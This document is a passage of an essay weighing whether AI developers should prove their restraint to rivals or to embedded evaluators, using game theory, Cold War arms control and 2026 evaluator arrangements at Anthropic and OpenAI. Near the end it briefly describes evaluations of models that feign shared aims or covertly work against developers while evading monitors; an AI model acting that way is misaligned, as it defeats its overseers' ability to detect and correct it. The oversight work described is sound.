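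Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Amodei describes this as the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares it with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators were to have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and to publish without its editorial control. Limits on the rate of progress, however, were to wait for coordination, although Anthropic delayed a training run on its own in November.

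Amodei thus accepts that a developer need not hold back alone, but he does not accept that it may wait for others before admitting outside evaluators. The difference matters because a company that stops training while its rivals continue may fall behind, whereas one that admits evaluators can go on training while they work. Hobbes's warning about becoming prey applies much more clearly to stopping alone than to admitting evaluators.

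### If everyone waits

A weakness of a conditional duty is that everyone can satisfy it by doing nothing. If each developer will open its records only after the others have, all the records stay closed, even if they all want a pause.

Two developers that each offer to disclose evidence of their restraint if the other does can exchange it on the same day, perhaps through an intermediary who releases nothing until both have delivered. If each insists that the other disclose first, neither can begin. Anthropic's offer is of the first kind, but the systems needed for a simultaneous exchange do not yet exist, so one developer may have to move first.

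The assurance game shows when that would pay. Suppose developers A and B are both racing, so each gets 2. If A commits itself to restraint, it gets 4 if B follows and 0 if B keeps racing. Let *q* be the probability that B follows. A then expects 4*q*, so going first pays only if

4*q* > 2, that is, when *q* > 1/2.

This is lower than the assurance threshold of two thirds. In the simultaneous game, A might get 3 by racing while B held back. Here B will hold back only if A does so first, so by holding back A gives up only the 2 it would get from mutual racing.

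If B has the payoffs in the table and believes A, it will want to follow, because joining A gives it 4 and racing gives it 3. A's only doubts are therefore whether B has those payoffs and whether B will believe it. Suppose A thinks it 70% likely that B prefers mutual restraint, and 60% likely that B, if it does, would believe a bare announcement. Then *q* is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and A should keep racing. If opening A's records raised the 60% to 90%, *q* would be 63%. Restraint would then be worth 2.52 to A, and A should go first as long as opening the records reduced its payoff by less than 0.52.

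More rivals make going first harder. If four others must all follow and they decide independently, each must be about 84% likely to follow before the chance that all four do exceeds one half. In practice, their decisions would probably influence one another, which could raise or lower that chance.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, gives some reason to think that rivals might match a developer's restraint. He considers two countries deciding whether to rush to build superintelligence. If one rushes alone, it faces a 50% risk of human extinction and otherwise shapes the future. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the outcome if humanity survives is worth something between a victory for one and a victory for the other. If extinction is worth 0, a country's own victory 1, its rival's victory *v*, and the shared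 outcome the midpoint of the two victories, then holding back is better than rushing alone when 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 > 0.5, or when *v* is above about 0.11. A country would have to see its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction to prefer racing against a rival that was holding back.

The result depends on both sides accepting those risks. Carlsmith warns that someone who does not believe in the danger may race regardless of what others do. He also thinks that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect their opponent to race will race too. Credible signs of willingness, in his view, make cooperation more likely. If he is right, a developer that waits for proof of its rivals' good faith may be undermining that good faith.

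### What it costs to open up first

A developer can also open its records while it continues to race. It then risks only *c*, the amount it loses by disclosing, instead of everything it would lose by restraining itself alone. As before, disclosure is worth twice the amount *d* by which it raises the chance of mutual restraint, so opening up first is worthwhile when 2*d* > *c*. If *d* is 0.2, disclosure is worthwhile when *c* is below 0.4. This is a fifth of the 2 that a developer would lose if it held back and its rival raced, so a company that would lose too much by slowing down first may still benefit from opening its records before its rival does.

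Embedded evaluators probably do impose only a small burden on a developer. Competitors see only what the evaluators publish, and the main burdens are staff time, embarrassing findings and the danger of a leak. Giving evaluators access may even help the company. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is his account of his own strategy, but if it is accurate, openness is less burdensome and more persuasive than the simple calculation assumes.

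Disclosing the records that would best prove a pause, such as training schedules and detailed logs of each chip's activity, could do a developer much more harm. Suppose a developer is three months ahead, and losing that lead would be as bad as restraining itself alone, a loss of 2. If the harm grows in proportion to the time lost, a loss of 0.4 corresponds to about 18 days. Disclosure would be worth the risk if it helped a rival catch up by a week, but not if it gave away a training method that saved the rival a month. A developer can therefore have a good reason to refuse to publish its methods, but that reason does not justify refusing to admit evaluators.

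The value of *d* is just as uncertain. Antitrust law may prevent rivals from agreeing to a joint pause even if they want one. Rivals may also distrust the company's motives, and could reasonably suspect that a joint slowdown would preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. But Karpf also reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and the White House later advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. These responses suggest that *d* is above zero, though neither executive gave up anything by praising the plan.

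Disclosure may be worthwhile for the group even when it costs one company too much. B gains as much as A does from mutual restraint, so with *d* at 0.2, A's disclosure is worth 0.4 to each of them, or 0.8 in total. If it costs 0.6, A will refuse to bear the cost alone, but if they split it equally, each would pay 0.3 for a gain of 0.4. A government can solve this problem by requiring every developer to disclose at the same time, or by paying for tools that make disclosure cheaper. The employees' request for public support therefore makes good sense, and a developer that cites the cost of going first as a reason not to disclose ought to support it.

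### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed breaking the same deadlock in the Cold War with what he called an arms race in reverse. One side takes a small, peaceful step without waiting for an agreement, invites the other to respond, and takes larger risks only as the other reciprocates. The strategy became known as GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction.

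The American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces Osgood's rules for steps to reduce tension. The steps should vary in kind and place, and the opponent should not be able to predict them. The side taking them must sincerely want to reduce tension. It must publicly announce each step beforehand as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite the opponent to reciprocate. It must also continue for a considerable time even if the opponent does not respond at once. Osgood therefore rejects a strict conditional duty for small risks but keeps it for large ones.

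Small steps let a developer learn whether its rival will reciprocate while risking less. Suppose A gains 2 if both developers restrain themselves, loses 2 if only A does, and thinks there is a 40% chance that B would reciprocate. Committing to full restraint at once changes A's expected payoff by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2, a loss of 0.4. If A instead takes a step one tenth as large, and goes on to full restraint only if B reciprocates, it risks losing only 0.2. Its expected payoff then changes by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.2, a gain of 0.68. On these assumptions, the small step is worth taking if the chance that B would reciprocate exceeds about 9%, compared with 50% for full restraint at once.

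An insincere rival can exploit this by reciprocating A's small step so that A will take a large one. If more than about 63% of insincere rivals would do so, A would again be better off racing. Raising the risk gradually, as Osgood proposed, is a partial defence because the rival has to give up more at each stage to keep up the pretence.

The idea got a rough test in 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of Kennedy's speech negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two governments. The Soviets also refrained from atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated a treaty. Kennedy was not knowingly following Osgood, however. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that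 he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

The thaw had stalled by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whom Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, blamed excessive public hopes, objections from allies such as West Germany, and the approach of an election year. The Soviets had also begun to offer initiatives, so Washington had to respond or look like the obstacle. Many of the gestures had been mainly psychological, and neither side gave up anything that closed off its future options. Even the test ban allowed underground tests. Osgood's method got the two governments to talk and to quickly take steps that required little sacrifice, but it did not lead them to take steps that required more.

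AI developers have less time than the superpowers had. A company with a three-month lead can make concessions that its rivals don't match only until the lead runs out. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Governments may have more room to go first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States begin by regulating its own developers, tighten the limits if China does the same, and relax them if China accelerates. Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, because the models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. If that raised the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 in the assurance game, going first would be the better choice when the chance of being followed exceeded one third, instead of one half.

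Osgood's method also needs steps that the other side can see. Foreign instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so the Soviets did not have to take Kennedy's word for the moratorium. A rival has no comparable way to detect that a developer has left its chips idle for six weeks. Admitting evaluators is a better opening step than an unverified pause, because rivals can ask the evaluators whether they have the access the company announced.

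## The case for keeping safety conduct secret

A developer can sincerely restrain its AI work and still have good reasons to keep the proof from its rivals. It cannot take back records of its training methods once a competitor has read them. The developer is free to withhold or release the records if disclosure would harm only itself, but it may have a duty to withhold them if investors or the public would suffer too.

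### Trade secrets and investors

Training methods take more work to discover than to copy. A laboratory may need many failed experiments to find a better mix of training data, and a competitor who learns the result can skip them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the economic argument for secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Sharing an idea lets more people use it immediately, but a company that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to pay for new ones. A rule against trade secrets could therefore slow innovation. Some incentives would remain, because copying takes time, which gives the originator a head start, and because talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

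A company can defend secrecy by appealing to its investors' interests, which is a better argument for one that has called for slower progress than the objection that disclosure would discourage innovation. Investors expect managers to protect the research they funded, and the law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that showed competitors its training recipe could destroy the asset for good, and managers may have no right to do that to something investors paid for.

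However, investors can agree to some disclosure, and Anthropic had publicly called for verified slowdowns months before it sold them shares. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. More importantly, a pause will often cost investors more than proving it would. A board that can justify postponing a major training run for six weeks can probably justify showing that it did so, provided the evidence doesn't reveal its methods.

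### Theft

Security gives a developer a stronger reason for secrecy, because the theft of a model can harm other people as well as the company. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model can do, can run it without the developer's safeguards.

To prove that it has stopped training, a developer might have to disclose where its computing clusters are, how their networks connect, what software controls them and who has access. These details would help an attacker plan to steal its models. A stolen model might harm other people, and the developer cannot accept that risk on their behalf. It may therefore have to withhold the details even from rivals it trusts, because their security may be weak.

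Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how Chinese laboratories have used deception to gain access to American models and trained their own models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. But distillation relies on the answers a model gives its users, so secrecy about chips or training schedules would not prevent it. The case for withholding safety records therefore depends on other kinds of theft, and it is much stronger for a diagram of a company's network, from which an attacker could learn a great deal, than for the number of chips the company owns, which would be of little use.

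### Helping rivals catch up

A developer that pauses because AI is advancing too fast would defeat its own purpose if proving that it had paused helped everyone else advance. Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it could make the race closer, because developers who all have the same algorithms and source code are separated only by computing power and data. He imagines a leader that needs six more months to make a working system safe. If that leader is eight months ahead, it can do the safety work and still finish first. But if the records it opened to prove an earlier pause have saved its rivals three months, it is only five months ahead, and must either cut the safety work short or lose the lead to a developer that may be less careful.

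The argument that disclosing safety conduct speeds up rivals is weaker for a company that already speeds them up in other ways. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so the argument depends on how much disclosure would add to that acceleration.

Sharing knowledge can also secure restraint from a rival. *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader chooses what to share, whereas a developer that opens its training logs to prove a pause may be unable to control what its rivals learn.

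### Rivals who will never reciprocate

A developer that publishes proof of its restraint shows it to rivals who will never hold back as well as to those who might. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a government determined to get there first would welcome proof that an American company had stopped.

A hostile government might also misread a developer's records. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it was strong enough to attack, and that even sincere intentions can change as power grows. A hostile government could therefore read all of a developer's records and still think that the developer, or the government behind it, would abandon restraint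 once it was strong enough. Records that revealed a large lead might even alarm it. Patell and Guest warn that a state that feels sufficiently threatened by American AI may consider preventive action, and they cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

These dangers justify withholding evidence from a hostile rival, but not from one that would reciprocate, and a developer may not know which kind it faces. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would find out by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. They would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

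### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Mathematical models of technology races support a more general worry that competitors may take greater risks when they know more about one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

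A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is only 0.1 ahead accepts 90%. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, so most of the danger comes from cases in which every team happens to be weak.

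For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a company can't achieve it by keeping secrets, since it would also have to be ignorant of its own abilities. Only the last two columns matter for disclosure. Sharing information about capabilities raises the danger between bitter rivals but lowers it in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skimping on safety matters more than capability.

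In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a number, *m*, for how decisive a small lead is. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and over 99% when it is 50. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6.

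Below that level, openness makes the race safer. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but are tempted to cut safety to win when they learn that they are close. When luck matters a great deal, close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the reduced competition between distant rivals has the larger effect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find Cold War examples of both revealed progress and secrecy speeding up a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it was slightly behind in space and hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. In the missile race, secrecy led the United States to overestimate its rival. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would soon have hundreds. The Americans built missiles rapidly, and by 1961 they had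 learned that they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. An inspection could have exposed the bluff. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since each is the only example of its combination of secrecy and distance between rivals.

The leading AI developers are close together, so publishing their capabilities would be dangerous if a small lead decides the race. Companies have overtaken one another several times without anyone dropping out, which suggests that a small lead is not decisive. But if AI begins to improve itself with little human help, a lead of a few weeks could become permanent, which would greatly strengthen the case for keeping capabilities secret.

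Neither model includes agreements to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and so to reach agreements where they need them.

### When an inspection reveals too much

Even rivals who both want an agreement may be unable to find an inspection that both can accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) traces this difficulty to two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating. Under the security requirement, they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement.

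Inspections reliable enough to deter cheating may also reveal too much to a rival. As a simplified example, suppose a secret training run would leave a developer 3 units better off if undetected and 2 units worse off if detected. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 60%. If the developer can safely allow inspections with up to a 75% chance of detection, any level between 60% and 75% will work. If anything above 50% would show a rival how to overtake it, no level will work, and the two sides race even though both would prefer the agreement.

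Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, this conflict is the only thing that can rule out an agreement. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a side was cheating, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend on how many other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might have exposed weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which other countries' spies could count from outside.

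A state that restrains itself but resists verification can still end up at war, as Iraq did. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not be sure the programmes had stopped, and this contributed to the war of 2003.

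The records that would prove an AI company had paused could also expose many of its other secrets. A chip log detailed enough to rule out a hidden pretraining run could show how large the company's models are and which experiments it abandoned. It might also reveal that the company's lead was smaller than rivals had assumed, and so encourage them to race. Cryptographic methods may reduce these risks by letting a developer prove a statement about its records without disclosing them.

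### Capability and compliance

The arguments for secrecy are easier to judge after separating two kinds of information. Capability information covers how good a developer's models are, how it trains them and how fast they are improving. Compliance information covers whether the developer kept to a stated limit, such as starting no pretraining runs between November and January. Rivals need compliance information to decide whether to hold back.

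A truthful yes or no to that question reveals no training method, so it doesn't help anyone train a model. It also doesn't tell a thief how to break into a data centre. Trade secrets, theft and acceleration are therefore reasons to protect the evidence behind the answer, but not the answer itself.

A company that intends to race benefits from knowing that the leader has stopped, so even confirming that a pause is real carries a danger. But a developer that announces a pause to win restraint from rivals wants them to believe it, so it cannot easily object that proof would convince them. It could make that objection only if it could show the proof to some rivals and hide it from the rest.

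The race models also concern capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable the others are but never observe how much safety the others choose, and making safety visible could help them. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. The leader then sets its safety at 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%, and the expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the runner-up. If both chose full safety, they would get 1 and 0.5. But the runner-up could then get almost 0.9 by secretly cutting its safety just enough to win, so neither team can count on the better outcome unless it can check what the other does.

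Bostrom likewise judges openness by what a developer reveals. He favours openness about an organisation's goals and governance, and about safety techniques as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He sees openness about capabilities as mixed, because it would help society prepare but might intensify the race. Information about whether a company kept its commitments fits best under governance, which he thinks developers should generally be open about.

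The two kinds of information can't be separated when the limit is on progress itself. A developer would have to show how good its models were to prove that it had kept a limit based on perplexity, the measure OpenAI has proposed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that OpenAI's own figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers the need for shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this.

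Those figures covered only 13 models, but outsiders quickly learned a good deal from them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's results had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence that pretraining still works, which is useful to any competitor deciding whether to spend more on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures "at a real cost to itself".

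Even a simple delay reveals something about a company's position. When Anthropic announced a delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, competitors learned roughly when its next pretraining run would begin and could estimate when to expect the resulting model. They would learn more from the original schedule, which an examiner would need to measure the delay. They might also infer that a company willing to wait was comfortably ahead.

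Proving that a training run stayed under a compute cap reveals less to rivals when the cap is loose. Suppose rivals think that a developer's largest training run used between 0 and 10 units of compute. Proof that it used less than 5 rules out half of that range, while proof that it used less than 9 rules out only a tenth. But the looser cap also shows much less restraint, so a developer can fully protect its position only by proving a cap too loose to reassure anyone.

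### Real secrets and convenient ones

Any company that controls the evidence can use these arguments as an excuse for secrecy. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) points to Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has also redacted parts of METR's report on the company.

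Rivals can reasonably treat a developer's refusal to open up as evidence of guilt, though Iraq's behaviour shows that it is not proof. Suppose rivals think there is a 50% chance that a developer is restraining itself, and they expect 40% of restrained developers to refuse an inspection, compared with 80% of unrestrained ones. A refusal then lowers their estimate to 33%. If restrained developers had so much to lose from inspections that they refused as often as unrestrained ones, a refusal would not change the estimate.

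When a developer refuses to disclose its safety conduct, rivals can learn more from the reasons it gives than from the refusal itself. A company with a real secret can usually explain who would misuse the information and what harm they would do, without revealing the secret. A company that vaguely cites competitive sensitivity could be hiding anything, including a broken promise.

Consistency about what to keep secret is harder to fake. A company that publishes its training results when they are impressive has shown that it can tolerate competitors knowing them, so it can't convincingly claim that the next results must stay secret just when they would show whether it had kept to a limit.

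A developer's response to less revealing checks is probably the best test of whether its reasons for secrecy are sincere. A developer that objects to handing over network diagrams should be willing to accept an inspection that does not need them. If it also refuses to let someone who has promised confidentiality examine its records and report only yes or no, it is probably trying to hide the answer.

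Many of these secrets also lose their value with time. A training schedule is valuable before a model's release but worth very little a year later. A developer could therefore deposit sealed records with a third party and let rivals read them after an agreed period. This would not reassure a competitor that must decide this month whether to race, but the developer would have less to gain by lying now because it knows rivals will eventually read the records.

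## The case for showing independent evaluators instead of rivals

A third party could read a developer's confidential records while they are still current and tell competitors only whether the developer is holding back. On this view, a developer that seeks mutual restraint does owe proof, but to the evaluator rather than to its rivals, who would learn the verdict without seeing most of the evidence.

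Showing restraint to independent evaluators would satisfy much of the earlier case for verification. People endangered by AI, like air passengers, need someone competent to examine the danger, and reciprocity requires only that a developer accept the same examination it wants for others. An evaluator that builds no frontier models also has little to gain from exploiting what it learns, which eases the conflict Coe and Vaynman found between making inspections thorough enough to deter cheating and keeping them safe enough to allow. However, rivals must trust the evaluator, and the arrangements of 2026 give some idea of how far they could.

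### Anthropic's reasons for inviting evaluators

The month after Amodei's September pledge of embedded evaluators, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wants to answer publicly for its safety decisions, but it thinks it can't publish some of the information it holds, either because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, as details of compute and training are. It therefore shows this information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

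Anthropic asks that evaluators be expert and independent. They must know how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They should not hold equity in the company or depend on it for money.

Anthropic extends Amodei's comparison with banking by likening METR's six staff members to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their access fairly well, since they have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it fits their authority badly, because a bank examiner works for a public agency that can demand documents and order changes, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can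 revoke whatever authority METR has.

Bank examiners also report mainly to their agency, which keeps most of their findings confidential. A competing bank relies on the agency to act on what the examiners find. METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, so its influence depends almost entirely on what it can publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, but it has no veto over them, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

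### Evidence that people can judge

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has given the best general argument for an intermediary, although she was writing about hospitals, schools and public bodies. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she argues that a society should aim for well-placed trust, not simply more trust. People place trust well when they give it to the trustworthy and withhold it from others. To do this, they need evidence they can judge about whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

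O'Neill denies that maximal transparency supplies such evidence. Publishing everything ends secrecy but not deception, and readers may learn nothing from a mass of material that nobody can check. People who know that the public will read all their records may also write them more evasively. She prefers what she calls intelligent accountability, in which people with enough time and experience judge an institution's work independently and report their judgement in terms that others can follow.

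If Anthropic gave OpenAI the complete activity logs of its chips, OpenAI would have a lot of information but might still not know whether the logs covered every chip. A one-paragraph report from an evaluator who had checked the logs against electricity use, purchase records and interviews could be more useful. O'Neill's argument therefore supports using an intermediary, but it also rules out a bare verdict from an unknown one, because a rival would have no more to judge than it had with the developer's own announcement.

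Rivals can judge an evaluator more easily than they can judge a developer, because an evaluator has few commercial secrets. It can publish its methods, funding, conflicts of interest and past disagreements with the companies it examines. In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

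An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host probably wouldn't have published this criticism. But METR could criticise the survey in public because the survey was in the report. Readers are much less able to judge an evaluator when it relies on evidence they can't see, as METR did in the autumn.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

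*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model had become available to most employees. That date matters because a model can start helping to build its successor long before the public hears of it. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it checked Anthropic's records rather than repeating its tests.

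Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is too narrow because it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also considered evidence besides benchmarks in its overall judgement, and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose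 evidence. Research as a whole may speed up by less than that, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

These qualifications are easily lost in retelling. According to the summary of an AP (2026) story, Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the summary omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. A competitor deciding whether to race might read only that summary.

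### What Anthropic published and what METR read

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version, as Brinsa describes it, was less confident. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

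The public statement may well have been true. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's November estimate compared it with the company's past pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is below two. But a reader of the public report would have thought that the figure was further below two, and that Anthropic was more certain of it, than the private report justified.

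The difference affected a safety judgement too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that an embedded evaluator can tell outsiders something they could not learn from the developer's announcements. A claim of restraint could mislead in the same way. A company might truthfully announce that it had started no new pretraining run, while an internal document showed that it had moved the same chips to an unusually large post-training run. Only someone who had read both the announcement and the document could point out the difference.

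### The dispute over redactions

The public could see the main conclusions of METR's November assessment but not much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It said it did this to keep confidential material from speeding up its competitors.

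Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason to redact them, especially for a developer that calls for a slower race.

METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team did not fully agree. If the evidence had been a simple count of chips, it would matter less that only one group of evaluators had read it. But when experts could reasonably draw different conclusions, showing the evidence to only one group means readers don't hear from those who would have disagreed.

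Anthropic had also chosen what to remove from a report about itself. It could not alter METR's conclusions, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that table, readers might have assumed that the report contained all the important evidence.

A second evaluator, under the same duty of confidentiality, could read the hidden evidence and publish only whether it agreed with the first. That would add a second judgement without showing competitors the evidence. METR (2025) had similar access when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what had been withheld from readers.

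### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman answered Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task.

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
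| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a broader assessment planned for 2027 |

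OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo's terms, reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest.

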